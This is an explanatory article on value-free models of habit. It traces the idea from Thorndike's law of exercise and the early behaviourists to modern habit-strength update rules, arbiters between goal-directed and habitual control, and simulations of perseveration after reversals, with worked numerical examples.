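# Value-free models of habit: learning by repeating past actions

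## What is a habit, and what would make it value-free?

In everyday speech, a habit is something a person does often and with little thought. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what produces such behaviour, and since the 2000s many of them have expressed their answers as mathematical models of learning. The prevailing models in neuroscience treat a habit as a stored estimate of how much reward an action has brought. In value-free models, a habit strengthens each time a person or animal performs an action in a given situation, whether or not a reward follows. People mostly repeat actions that have brought reward, so the two kinds of model often predict the same behaviour. Most of the dispute concerns the less common cases in which the action repeated most often is not the one that has brought the most reward.

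### The drive to the old address

In *The Law of Recency*, Giesen, Schmidt and Rothermund (2020) describe a familiar slip in which someone who has recently moved house heads for their old home after a long day at work. Suppose this person has turned left out of the office car park every evening for six years and now needs to turn right. Why might they still turn left?

The driver may want something to the left, such as a shop near the old flat. Or the driver may have briefly forgotten the move and be planning a trip to the old flat itself. Either way the turn serves a purpose, and a driver who remembered the move and had no shopping to do would turn right.

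The driver may instead turn left because doing so at this exit has worked out well in the past. Well over a thousand left turns here have ended in dinner and a rest, and the driver's brain has kept a running score of how well they work out. The score is just a number and contains no information about the flat or the dinner, so signing a new lease doesn't change it.

Alternatively, there is no score, and the driver turns left because they have done so there many times before. On this explanation, the pleasant evenings mattered only because they gave the driver a reason to keep making the turn. The same number of left turns towards a dull evening would have produced the same tendency.

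The example depends on the car park having stayed the same. *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change*, which draws on a British household survey, found that concern for the environment predicted lower car use only among people who had recently moved. This fits the idea that a move weakens travel habits by removing the cues that trigger them. But the slip can also happen without a move. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes a researcher who was driving to the laboratory before realising it was Sunday and the errand was to the grocery store. The researcher still got to the store, so a current goal could override whatever had produced the wrong turns.

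### Rewards, values and two ways of learning

Modellers state these explanations in terms of reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. A stimulus is something the learner perceives, such as the sight of the car park exit. A state is the whole situation at the moment of choice, and an action is what the learner does there. An outcome is what the action brings about, such as arriving at the flat, and reward is a number for how good that outcome is for the learner. Reward also depends on the learner's condition. For example, water is worth more to a thirsty animal (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*). The value of an action is the total future reward the learner expects from it. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, define a policy as the function that gives the probability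 of each action in each state.

Dolan and Dayan set two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. It has to reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the learner has to want that outcome at the moment of choosing. The driver who turns left for the shop meets both. The usual formal version of this kind of control is model-based reinforcement learning. The learner keeps a model of the world, which holds the probability that each action leads to each next state and the reward to expect there. When it has to choose, it uses the model to calculate the value of each action. If a left turn leads to the flat nine times in ten and to a closed road otherwise, and the flat is worth 10 and the closed road nothing, then turning left has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Once the flat is worth nothing, the same calculation gives 0, without the driver having to make the trip. The drawback is the amount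 of computation, since each further junction multiplies the futures to consider. Dolan and Dayan note that the load on working memory soon becomes unrealistic.

Model-free reinforcement learning does without the model. In an illustration from Morris and Cushman, a model-based learner knows that turning left leads to Cedar Street, and a model-free learner knows only that turning left is good. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give a simple rule for learning how good:

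Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the action's stored, or "cached", value, r is the reward just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. If Q = 0.5, α = 0.2 and r = 1, the new value is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

A drive home has many turns and the reward comes at the end, so the value of a turn cannot depend on its immediate reward alone. Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, adds the best stored value available in the next state to the reward r. A turn that brings no reward itself therefore gains value if it leads to a junction where one option has a high stored value.

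Values alone do not settle what the learner does. The softmax rule turns them into choice probabilities:

P(k) = exp(βQₖ) / Σᵢ exp(βQᵢ)

Here P(k) is the probability of choosing option k, the sum runs over all the options, and β sets how strongly the values influence the choice. If left has a value of 0.6 and right 0.4, then β = 3 gives a left turn with probability exp(1.8) / (exp(1.8) + exp(1.2)) ≈ 0.65. At β = 0 both turns are equally likely, and when β is large the learner almost always picks the option with the higher value.

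A driver who relies on cached values will probably turn left on the first evening after the move, because the value of left is still high. Arriving at the old house brings no reward, so the prediction error is negative and the value of left drops (from 0.6 to 0.48, with the same learning rate). A value-free learner makes the same first mistake, but turning left slightly strengthens its tendency to turn left, and only turning the other way will weaken that tendency.

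### Devaluation, degradation and perseveration

Researchers cannot observe goals or cached values directly, so they look for their effects on behaviour. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter trains an animal or a person to perform an action for some outcome, such as pressing a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unwanted by letting the animal eat as much as it will or by pairing the food with illness. When the animal gets the lever back, it should press less if it is goal-directed than an animal whose food is still good. Wood and Rünger (2016) explain in *Psychology of Habit* that the experimenter withholds the food during this test because the animal could otherwise learn from the changed reward during the test itself. Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before but breaks its connection with the lever by delivering food just as often whether or not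 the animal presses. Pressing now achieves nothing, so a goal-directed animal should slow down.

A drop in pressing is good evidence of a goal, but persistence is harder to interpret. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, points out that the treatment may have been too weak, the sample too small, or the goal different from the one the experimenter targeted. The driver might keep to the old road because it is prettier, and changing how attractive the old flat is would not reveal that. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, object that calling persistent behaviour habitual means affirming a null result. An animal that was confused or had impaired goal-directed control would also persist.

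A more basic difficulty for the dispute over value-free habits is that a cached value and a tendency built by repetition both predict persistence after devaluation. On the cached-value account, the animal learned the value of pressing the lever while the food was good, and spoiling the food away from the lever does not change that value. No food comes during the test, so the value of pressing falls at the same rate whether or not the food was spoiled. A devaluation test can identify goal-directed behaviour, but it cannot by itself show what kind of learning produced behaviour that is not goal-directed.

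Perseveration is repeating an earlier choice more often than its rewards justify, so measuring it requires a model of how rewards should affect choice. If two slot machines have equal stored values, for example, the softmax rule predicts that a player will choose each half the time. A player who returns to the last machine on 70 per cent of turns is perseverating by that standard. Modellers often capture the excess with a choice kernel, a term that depends on recent choices but not on their rewards. If the model's value estimates are wrong, some of the apparent perseveration may be an artefact.

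### What researchers mean by "habit"

In the classic psychological sense, a habit is a link in memory between a stimulus and a response, strong enough that the stimulus alone triggers the response. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, contrast this with the model-free account, in which the stimulus retrieves a stored value and the learner acts on that value. In both accounts, a habit is something inside the person that causes behaviour.

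Many researchers who work with animals define habit by a test result, as behaviour that continues after devaluation or contingency degradation. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) lists this among several working definitions. Another uses a maze in which a rat learns to reach food by turning right, and the experimenter then starts it from the opposite side. A rat that uses landmarks turns left and finds the food, while a rat that has learned a response turns right again, which counts as a habit. Anyone can check definitions of this sort, but those that rely on devaluation or degradation inherit the weaknesses of those tests.

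Other psychologists stress automaticity. Wood and Rünger define habits as behaviour that is activated by recurring cues and does not respond to short-term changes in goals. They add that most habits are also fast, rigid and involve limited thought. Giesen and colleagues define habits as automatic behaviour that comes from learning or experience. They deliberately leave open what kind of learning, so value-based and value-free theorists could both accept the definition. De Houwer is less happy with it, because the features of automaticity do not always occur together and a researcher has to say which of them count.

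Lay people often use "habit" more simply, to mean something a person does a lot. Wood and Rünger report research in which people recorded once an hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. About 43 per cent of their actions were ones they performed almost daily and usually in the same setting. This figure measures repetition, not the share of actions that run on habit. It would include a daily pill whether the person took it after checking the calendar or swallowed it without noticing.

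These differences matter more because the various measures of habit don't seem to agree. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues compared six laboratory tasks in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) and found no evidence that the different approaches overlap or that they are associated with people's reports of their everyday habits.

### What "value-free" does and does not claim

A learning update is value-free if it uses the action the learner took but not the reward that followed or the reward the learner expected. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, apply the same standard to a brain signal, whose size should not change with an action's outcome or predicted value. Their candidate is an action prediction error, which is the action taken minus how predictable it was in that situation. It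 has the same form as a reward prediction error, with the action in place of the reward.

"Value-free" is easy to confuse with "model-free". A model-free learner does not represent what its actions lead to, but reward drives everything it learns. Published work does not always use these terms consistently. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) uses "value-free reinforcement learning" for a learner that caches action values, which is usually called "model-free". Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, combine a value-free habit controller, which counts past sequences of key presses, with a controller they call goal-directed. The second controller learns by the Q update given above, which many other researchers treat as the rule for habits.

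A stimulus-response link that contains no value is not necessarily value-free, because reward may have built it. Wood and Rünger describe a process in which an unexpected reward triggers the release of dopamine, which strengthens the connection between the situation and the action just performed. A habit of that kind could not have formed in the same way without reward. A link is value-free only if it would have grown just as much with no reward, provided the action had occurred as often.

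In a value-free theory, reward does not change habit strength directly, but it can do so indirectly because it usually has a large effect on how often an action occurs. The driver first chose the left turn because it led home, and kept choosing it for that reason until the habit formed. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* therefore calls a value-free habit a by-product of goal-directed learning. A theory that denied reward any influence would explain behaviour poorly, because a learner that only repeated its past actions could not find out which ones lead to reward. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude from modelling and experiments that action prediction errors alone cannot support reward-guided learning, and their model includes a second system alongside that learns from reward.

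The indirect influence of reward also makes the claim hard to check against ordinary behaviour. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* gives the example of a morning routine of coffee, shower and breakfast, which could have arisen because the sequence serves a person's goals or because the person has repeated it so many times. Most laboratory tasks have had the same problem because, as Nebe and colleagues observe, the frequency of a choice typically correlates with the value of its outcome. A participant who learns which of two options is more rewarding will choose it more often. By the end of training, that option has a higher value and has also been chosen more often, and either fact could explain the next choice.

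## Why did early psychologists propose learning by repetition, and why did Thorndike give it up?

The idea that repetition builds habits is older than experimental psychology. Philosophers from Aristotle to Hume and Mill held that ideas become linked in the mind, above all when they occur together, a view known as associationism. *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Postman, 1947) points out that motives played little part in associationism. In the nineteenth century, Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain added pleasure and pain. They proposed that an animal in difficulty moves in many ways until one movement happens to succeed, and that the pleasure of success makes the nerve pathway behind that movement easier to use again. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike spent much of his career testing both ideas.

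### Thorndike's two laws

Thorndike shut kittens in boxes that opened with a simple catch. A memoir of Thorndike on the National Academy of Sciences website (2024) describes how a kitten usually tried several more natural responses before it touched the catch. Over many trials, the useless responses faded and the right one came sooner. In earlier theories, repetition was the main cause of such learning, but Thorndike gave at least equal weight to the outcome.

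Thorndike (1911) stated two laws in *Animal Intelligence*. Under the law of effect, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation, and one followed by discomfort becomes less firmly connected. Under the law of exercise, a response becomes more strongly connected with a situation "in proportion to the number of times it has been connected" with it, and to the vigor and duration of those connections. Both laws hold only "other things being equal", since each can mask the other.

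Under the law of effect, learning depends on how soon the reward follows the response. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after 1, 5, 50 or 500 seconds. He thought a cat would learn fastest in the first and almost certainly never in the last. The law of exercise is value-free because the connection grows whenever the cat turns the button, regardless of when or whether the door opens. Thorndike wrote that an indifferent response made often may become more closely connected to a situation than a more satisfying response made rarely. So a trainer can teach an animal a response without reward or punishment, by getting the animal to make it much more often than any other response in that situation.

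Under both laws, the animal learns nothing about what its action leads to. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, stresses that for Thorndike satisfaction strengthened the link between situation and response but did not become part of it. On his account, the cat came, loosely speaking, to feel like turning the button, without expecting food. Thorndike nevertheless argued that the two laws could explain all learning, including imitation and reasoning.

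### Watson's attempt to do without reward

John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, kept the law of exercise and tried to drop the law of effect. According to the encyclopedia entry *Learning Theory*, he distrusted Thorndike's satisfying outcomes because they looked too much like pleasure, a state of mind. In 1914 he proposed that frequency and recency could explain most learning. A hungry animal in a box makes far more useless movements than useful ones, so he had to explain why repetition would favour the useful ones.

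His answer was that success ends the trial. Suppose an animal can do only two things, a useless movement A and a movement B that opens the box, and it does them in random order. In about half the trials A comes first and B follows. In the rest B comes first, and the animal gets out without doing A. Over six trials B will occur six times and A about three times. If each occurrence strengthens a movement equally, B will become the stronger habit. On this account, food matters only because it stops the animal from doing anything else in the box.

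The argument fails if the animal is as likely to repeat A as to switch to B. It will then perform A once per trial on average, as often as it performs B. Watson recognised this and replied that each movement changes what the animal sees and feels, which prompts a different movement next. This reply is plausible in a maze, where a rat that has turned round at the end of a blind alley is facing the way out, but less plausible for a cat that claws at the same bars for minutes.

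Watson also pointed to useless movements that had become fixed. One animal always ran all the way around a latch box before opening it, and kept doing so over a very large number of further trials. He took this to show that animals learn whatever they repeat. But food also came soon after the detour, so the law of effect could explain it equally well.

Recency was supposed to help because the successful movement is always the last one the animal makes in the box, so it should come earlier on the next trial. Watson admitted that this was hard to reconcile with the fact that animals learn in fewer trials when they get one a day than when they get five in a row, although the last success is much more recent in the second case. He suggested that some unknown disturbance might hide the benefit of recency when trials come close together.

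### The blindfold experiments

Thorndike moved in the opposite direction. Around 1930, after many years spent mostly on educational psychology, he returned to studying learning, largely with human volunteers. Hearst recounts that the results led Thorndike to admit "I was wrong", in part about exercise.

In the best known of these experiments, blindfolded people tried many hundreds of times to draw a line four inches long. When nobody told them how long their lines were, they did not generally become more consistent, and the lengths they had drawn most often at the start did not become more frequent. They improved when Thorndike told them the actual length after each attempt. He concluded that exercise might play some part in learning but not an important one, and that making a response mattered mainly because its effect could then strengthen it.

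According to the law of exercise, someone whose lines usually come out at three and a half inches should draw that length more and more often with practice. Thorndike found that this did not happen, which is evidence against the law. People sometimes take the experiment as proof that practice without feedback does not improve accuracy, but that finding alone would not count against the law, which does not predict better accuracy.

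How much the experiment counts against the law of exercise depends on how the strength of a connection affects choice, which the law did not specify. Suppose 30 of a volunteer's first 100 lines were about four and a quarter inches long. If the chance of drawing each length equals its share of the lines so far, the next line has a 30 per cent chance of being that length, and the expected share stays at 30 per cent however long the session lasts. The most common length tends to become more common only if stronger connections produce more than their share of choices, as happens under the softmax rule when β is large. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repeating a length does not make it increasingly common in this task, but repetition could still have a weaker influence.

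The improvement with feedback also does not show that reward strengthened the habit. Edward Tolman, a psychologist who thought that animals learn what to expect, and his co-workers argued that rewards and punishments can act as signals. A person who hears that a line was half an inch short knows to draw the next one longer, whether or not the feedback is satisfying.

Thorndike soon relied on repetition again. In another series of experiments, people answered each word on a long list with a number or another word, and the experimenter said "right" or "wrong". Thorndike compared how often people repeated a "wrong" answer with how often they would have by guessing. He concluded that merely giving an answer strengthened it more than hearing "wrong" weakened it. Postman calls this an implicit resurrection of the law of exercise.

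Critics replied that Thorndike's baseline was too low. He assumed that people choosing among five answers would repeat themselves 20 per cent of the time by chance, but people have favourites. Someone who picks one answer 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 15 per cent will give the same answer twice running with probability 0.4² + 4 × 0.15² = 0.25, even without learning. Experimenters who measured the baseline found that saying "wrong" did weaken answers, although Thorndike and his associates still found no such effect when they allowed for favourites. Modern studies of perseveration also have to allow for them.

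### Guthrie and Hull

Edwin Guthrie, another American behaviourist, went further than Watson and held that a single occurrence was enough for learning. His principle was that stimuli present when someone makes a movement will tend to bring that movement back when they recur. Appalachian State University's *Guthrie's Learning Principle* reproduces a passage in which he points out that this principle does not mention reinforcement or "pleasant effects". In his account, any later response to the same stimuli replaces the earlier one, so an animal will repeat the last thing it did in a situation. Escaping from a box, which is the cat's reward, preserves the response that got it out without strengthening it, because the cat has left the situation and cannot replace that response.

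Guthrie held that one trial is enough to form a link, but that practice still helps because the stimuli are slightly different every time, as TECFA's *Contiguity Theory (E. Guthrie)* summarises. Suppose the office car park has 100 features, and the driver notices a random 10 of them each evening. Every feature noticed is linked to the left turn at once, so 10 are linked after the first evening. On the second evening about one of the 10 noticed is already linked, so the total rises to about 19, and on the third to about 27. The habit therefore grows gradually, even though each link forms in a single trial. William Estes later built a mathematical theory on this idea. Lewis (2021), in *Learning Movements by Association without Reinforcement*, notes that Estes's version of Guthrie's ideas came to dominate many areas of learning theory, while psychologists largely forgot Guthrie's account of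 how animals learn sequences of movements.

Some recent evidence supports the emphasis on the last response. Melnikoff and colleagues report that in the colour-categorisation task of Giesen and colleagues, how recently a person had made a response predicted their next response better than how often they had made it. They doubt that recency explains habits in general, because standard habit experiments hold it constant and vary only the amount of practice.

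Clark Hull, whose theory gave the law of effect a central place, wrote the growth of a habit as an equation. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943) he defined habit strength as

H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

where N is the number of reinforced trials and a sets the speed of learning. With a = 0.03, habit strength is 1 − 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.50 after 10 trials and 1 − 10^(−1.5) ≈ 0.97 after 50. Early trials add a lot and later ones add less and less.

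A modern repetition rule gives the same curve. If each performance of an action closes a fixed fraction α of the gap between its current habit strength and 1, then a habit that starts from zero has a strength after N performances of

H = 1 − (1 − α)^N

The two equations are identical when 1 − α = 10^(−a), so Hull's a = 0.03 corresponds to α ≈ 0.067. A cached value also follows this curve if it starts at zero and every trial brings a reward of 1, so the shape of a learning curve cannot show which kind of learning produced it.

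Hull's N counts only reinforced repetitions, whereas a value-free theorist would count them all. Suppose a rat presses a lever 50 times and gets food on only 10 presses. Habit strength is 0.50 if only the 10 count and 0.97 if all 50 do. In practice the two counts are harder to tell apart, because Hull did not require food on every trial. Postman explains that Hull tied reinforcement to the reduction of a biological need but allowed a stimulus that regularly accompanies this reduction to become reinforcing too. If the click of the food dispenser counts as reinforcement, and perhaps the feel of the lever as well, few presses are clearly unreinforced.

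### Expectation, purpose and the return of exercise

Hull (1935), in *The Conflicting Psychologies of Learning*, called the wide disagreement among psychologists one of the most striking features of the field. The disagreement that most weakened both of Thorndike's laws was about whether animals learn movements at all. Critics insisted that an animal rarely learns a movement as such and instead uses movements as means to an end.

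In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the end. Once the rats found food there, their errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had been rewarded from the start. The law of effect had trouble explaining so large an improvement after only one or two rewards. The law of exercise also had trouble, since the rats had spent ten days practising wrong turns. Tolman proposed that the rats had learned the layout and used it when they had a reason to. Around 1980, the first devaluation experiments on lever pressing added evidence that a rat's behaviour can depend on how much it currently wants the outcome.

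Thorndike had hoped that stimulus-response links could explain all learning, but these results showed that they could not. Such links might still form, and many psychologists kept using them to explain habits. Reinforcement learning later supplied a mathematical theory of habit, which built on the law of effect and gave repetition no separate role.

Modellers returned to the law of exercise once they stopped using it to explain all of learning. Watson needed repetition to explain how the successful response is selected, and his argument for this was fragile. In current value-free models, another system selects the successful response, and repetition explains only why the action persists. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* traces the value-free view to Thorndike's law and identifies four computational models that follow it, from researchers in very different fields.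 All four draw on Hebbian learning, the principle that a connection between two units strengthens when both are active at once.

Such models are also practical because they need only a record of what someone did and in what setting. In the same paper, researchers fitted sensors to people's toothbrushes for about three weeks and calculated habit strength from the brushing alone. In both studies, this calculated strength was a better predictor of whether people would brush than their own reports of their habits. In the larger study, it was also a better predictor than a simple count of past brushing. Neither study varied how rewarding it was to brush, so the results support tracking repetitions but do not rule out a direct contribution from reward.

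## How does a model that learns only from repetition work?

Many later value-free models start from *Habits without Values*, which Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig circulated in 2016 and published in 2019. Their model contains two learners. One stores habit strengths and changes them according to which action occurred. The other is goal-directed and estimates how much reward each action will bring. A weighted sum of their outputs drives choice, and an arbiter sets the weights.

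### Updating habit strength

Every action available in a situation has its own habit strength, H. After each choice the learner updates all of them:

H ← H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others, and α is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the action prediction error. The strength of the chosen action moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and every other strength moves the same fraction of the way towards 0.

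With α = 0.1, an action that starts at zero has a strength of 0.1 after one performance, 0.19 after two, 0.65 after ten and 0.995 after 50. Suppose the driver has turned left out of the car park 50 times and then starts turning right every evening. Each right turn reduces the strength of turning left by a tenth and moves the strength of turning right a tenth of the way to 1. After six right turns, the strengths are 0.53 for left and 0.47 for right. After the seventh, they are 0.48 and 0.52, so turning right is now the stronger habit.

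A longer history makes a habit barely harder to reverse, because its strength cannot rise above 1. Seven right turns are enough after either 50 or 5,000 left turns. The maximum number of contrary choices needed is roughly 0.69/α, where α is the learning rate. A rule that counts choices has no such limit.

| Rule | Repetitions of the old action | Strength of the old action | Contrary choices until the new action is stronger |
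|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 10 | 0.65 | 5 |
| α = 0.1 | 50 | 0.995 | 7 |
| α = 0.01 | 500 | 0.993 | 69 |
| α = 0.001 | 6,000 | 0.998 | 692 |
| Plain count | 500 | 500 | 500 to draw level |

If a driver has turned left for six years, a week and a half of right turns reverses the habit when α = 0.1. When α = 0.01, it takes a little over three months of working days, and under a plain count it takes another six years. A week and a half seems too short for reversing an old habit, and six years seems far too long.

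A durable habit therefore needs a low learning rate, which makes it slow to build. To withstand 100 contrary choices, α has to be about 0.007, and the action then needs some 430 repetitions to reach a strength of 0.95. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, report that the 2019 model used rates of around 0.001 and about 6,000 training trials. A rat can press a lever that often, but someone who brushes their teeth twice a day for three weeks does so only 42 times, which gives a strength of 0.04 with a learning rate of 0.001. So a rate that suits lever pressing can't simply be applied to daily routines. Zhang and colleagues use the same equation with α = 0.04, because their simulated animals had at most 240 trials to form a habit.

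Modellers can let habits grow and decay at different rates. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* does this because people's reports of their own habits suggest that habits grow faster than they fade. With a growth rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.01, an old habit levels off at a strength of 0.91, and a new action needs 17 performances to overtake it instead of seven. The old habit still has a strength of 0.77 at that point, so both habits are strong at once. In this version, a habit also decays when its cue is absent. If the decay applies daily, a driver who takes a month's holiday comes back with about a quarter less habit strength. Under the 2019 rule, the habit's strength doesn't change during the holiday, because the driver hasn't done anything else at that exit.

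*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* uses a slightly more general rule that connects these cases. On each trial, every action's strength is multiplied by a factor D, and the chosen action then gains a fixed amount k. Setting D = 1 − α and k = α gives the 2019 rule. With D = 1, nothing fades and the strength is a plain count of past choices, close to Thorndike's law of exercise. At the other extreme, when α = 1 in the 2019 rule, only the latest choice matters, as *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* points out. This is close to what Guthrie proposed.

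### Why repetition needs a partner

The update does not include reward, so a learner using only this rule cannot discover which action is rewarded. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* describes an agent that applies the softmax rule only to habit strengths, all of which start at 0.5. If such an agent had two levers to press and only one delivered food, moving the food to the other lever would not change the probability of any series of presses. The agent would therefore have no better than an even chance of settling on the lever with the food, however long it practised.

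The learner may well settle on one lever, though. With α = 0.1 and β = 5, one press of the left lever raises its strength to 0.55 and lowers the other's to 0.45, and the chance of pressing left again rises from 0.5 to 0.62. Small leads like this tend to grow until the learner presses one lever about 99 per cent of the time. In half of runs, that lever is the empty one. With β = 1, past choices influence the next one too weakly, and the learner keeps pressing both levers.

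In the 2019 model, the goal-directed learner solves this problem. It tries both levers, finds that the left one delivers food and keeps pressing it. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues stress that the habit learner updates after every action, whichever controller produced it. A few hundred goal-directed presses of the left lever therefore leave a strong habit of pressing it. Mistakes become habits in the same way. If the goal-directed learner wrongly estimates that the right lever is better and presses it 300 times, the habit will favour the right lever.

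A simulation in *Remembrance of things practiced with fast and slow learning* gives one reason not to have the second learner learn from reward as well. Its neural network produces a response by adding the signals from two pathways. When reward trained both pathways, one quickly and one slowly, the sum was correct, but nothing made the two signals agree. Removing the fast pathway then left the network unable to respond correctly. In the other version, reward trained the first pathway and the second used a Hebbian rule. After enough practice, the second pathway could produce the response without the first.

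Any learner that uses reward to find good actions can supply the choices that the habit learner stores. It does not have to plan ahead. For example, *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) combines the habit update with ordinary cached values.

### Perseveration after a reversal

The simplest way to combine the two learners is to give each action k a score:

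score(k) = w·Qₖ + (1 − w)·Hₖ

Here Qₖ is the reward that the goal-directed learner expects from the action, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on goal-directed control. The softmax rule then applies to these scores. While the better action is also the more practised one, both terms favour it. When an experimenter reverses the rewards, the two terms favour different actions.

Miller and colleagues simulate a reversal. Action A brings a reward half the time and action B never does, and after 1,000 trials the probabilities swap. The goal-directed learner soon assigns B a higher expected reward, but the habit learner begins to favour B only after the simulated animal has been choosing it fairly consistently.

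A simplified calculation shows why the change takes so long. Let both weights be 0.5, with β = 10 and α = 0.01. By the end of training, A has a habit strength close to 1 and B close to 0. Suppose the goal-directed learner has already adjusted to the reversal and values A at 0 and B at 0.5. The score for A is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the score for B is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. The animal still chooses A about 92 per cent of the time, even though the goal-directed part of the score is higher for B.

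Choosing B 69 times in a row would reverse the habit, but the habit keeps the animal from doing so. At first it chooses B on about one trial in 12. Each choice of B slightly weakens the habit of choosing A and makes another choice of B more likely, so the change starts slowly and then speeds up. On average, the animal takes roughly 250 trials to start choosing B as often as A.

Cached values also change gradually, but each unrewarded choice of A lowers A's value, as happened for the driver after the move. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten such choices lower the value from 0.5 to 0.17.

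Zhang and colleagues simulated a human experiment to measure how much habit slows adaptation to a changed rule. On each trial, the participant saw one of two symbols and either pressed a button or held back. Pressing earned points for one symbol and holding back earned points for the other, until the rule reversed after 150 trials. Simulated participants without habit learning adapted in about 30 trials, while those with it needed more than 100.

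Mice also perseverate in this kind of task. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, mice turned a wheel in one of two directions for a liquid reward. The better direction gave a reward on 80 per cent of trials and the worse one on 20 per cent, and the two usually swapped after 125 to 175 trials. The researchers concluded that perseveration drove most of the choices. This fits the model, but a tendency to repeat choices could have other causes.

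### How the arbiter sets the weights

With fixed weights, a habit can become permanent. If w is 0.3 instead of 0.5 in the example above, A scores 0.7 after the reversal and B scores 0.15. The animal then chooses A on more than 99 per cent of trials, which keeps the habit near full strength, so in practice it never switches. But animals and people eventually adapt, so a model with a strong habit needs some way to change the weights.

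Modellers had already proposed several arbiters for models in which habits are cached values. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes an influential approach in which the controller with the less uncertain estimate of an action's value determines behaviour. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* uses a related rule that estimates each controller's reliability from its past prediction errors. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, time spent planning delays reward, so the animal plans only when it expects the better choice to make up for the delay.

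These rules are hard to apply to a value-free habit. They rely on both controllers providing information about reward, which lets the arbiter compare their accuracy or estimate how much planning would add. A habit strength of 0.9 does not predict any amount of reward, so the arbiter cannot use rewards to test its accuracy and needs some other basis for comparing the controllers.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig seem to have used two versions of the arbiter, which sets the balance between goal-directed and habitual control. *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world* (Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2016 version as responding to differences between the actual and expected rates of reward. In the simulated reversal, which uses that version, the weight on goal-directed control fell gradually as the habit grew and rose again after the rewards swapped. According to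 Zhang and colleagues, the 2019 version compares how much the expected outcomes differ between actions with how much the habit strengths differ, and favours the controller with the larger difference. Early in training, all the habit strengths are near zero, so goal-directed control dominates. After long training, the habit strengths of two actions may be 1 and 0 while their chances of reward are only 0.5 and 0, so control shifts towards the habit.

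The two arbiters could behave differently just after a reversal, when A no longer brings reward and the animal has not yet found out that B now does. The goal-directed learner expects almost no reward from either action, so the 2019 rule should give the habit more weight. An arbiter that reacts to missing rewards should give the habit less. Perseveration after a reversal therefore depends on the arbiter as well as on the habit-strength update.

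*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) combines a goal-directed system and a habit system using Bayes' rule, with the habit as the prior, so each system is weighted by its certainty. The habit system becomes more certain as the animal's actions become more consistent. Suppose a rat is deciding how vigorously to press a lever. The goal-directed system gives a vigour of 2, with a variance of 1, and the habit system gives 1. Early on, the habit's variance is 4, and the combined answer is (2/1 + 1/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 1.8. After long practice, the habit's variance might fall to 0.25, which lowers the answer to 1.2. The habit gains influence because the rat has behaved consistently, whether or not that behaviour brought more reward.

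The weights may also depend on the circumstances of each choice. In their experiment with key presses under time pressure, Wagner and colleagues sometimes showed people two targets and told them which locations paid more often. The practised sequence led to the better target on some trials and to the worse one on others. Participants relied on the habit when it matched their goal and suppressed it when it did not, which a single fixed weight cannot reproduce.

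### Models without an arbiter

Some models have no arbiter. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel add habit strength to cached value, so that 0.1 of habit strength counts for as much as 0.1 of expected reward. An option with a value of 0.7 and a strength of 0.5 then ties with one that has a value of 0.5 and a strength of 0.7. Pauli and colleagues describe a model that combines repetition and reward within the habit itself. In that model, repetition can keep strengthening an action after the reward has become fully predictable and no longer produces prediction errors.

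Zhang and colleagues object to arbiters for two reasons. They think evidence for such a component in the brain is still limited, and they point out that a softmax rule does not describe how a decision unfolds over time. In their alternative, the actions race towards a threshold. Habit strength determines where each action starts, and the expected outcomes determine how fast it advances.

Suppose the threshold is 1. The old action starts from its habit strength and advances by 0.02 per step, while the new, better action starts from zero and advances by 0.05. If the habit strength is 0.9, the old action reaches the threshold after five steps and is chosen. If it is 0.5, the old action would need 25 steps, so the new action is chosen after 20. But if a deadline forces a choice after ten steps, the old action is ahead, at 0.7 to 0.5. The same habit can therefore determine a hurried choice but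 not a slower one, without any change in the weights. The full model also includes noise, some leakage and competition between the actions.

### What the strength is attached to

The equation does not specify what counts as an action. When the driver turns left, the habit might be to make the same arm movement or to take the same road. If the car park's exit moved so that the old road was on the right, a habit of turning left and a habit of taking that road would lead to different mistakes.

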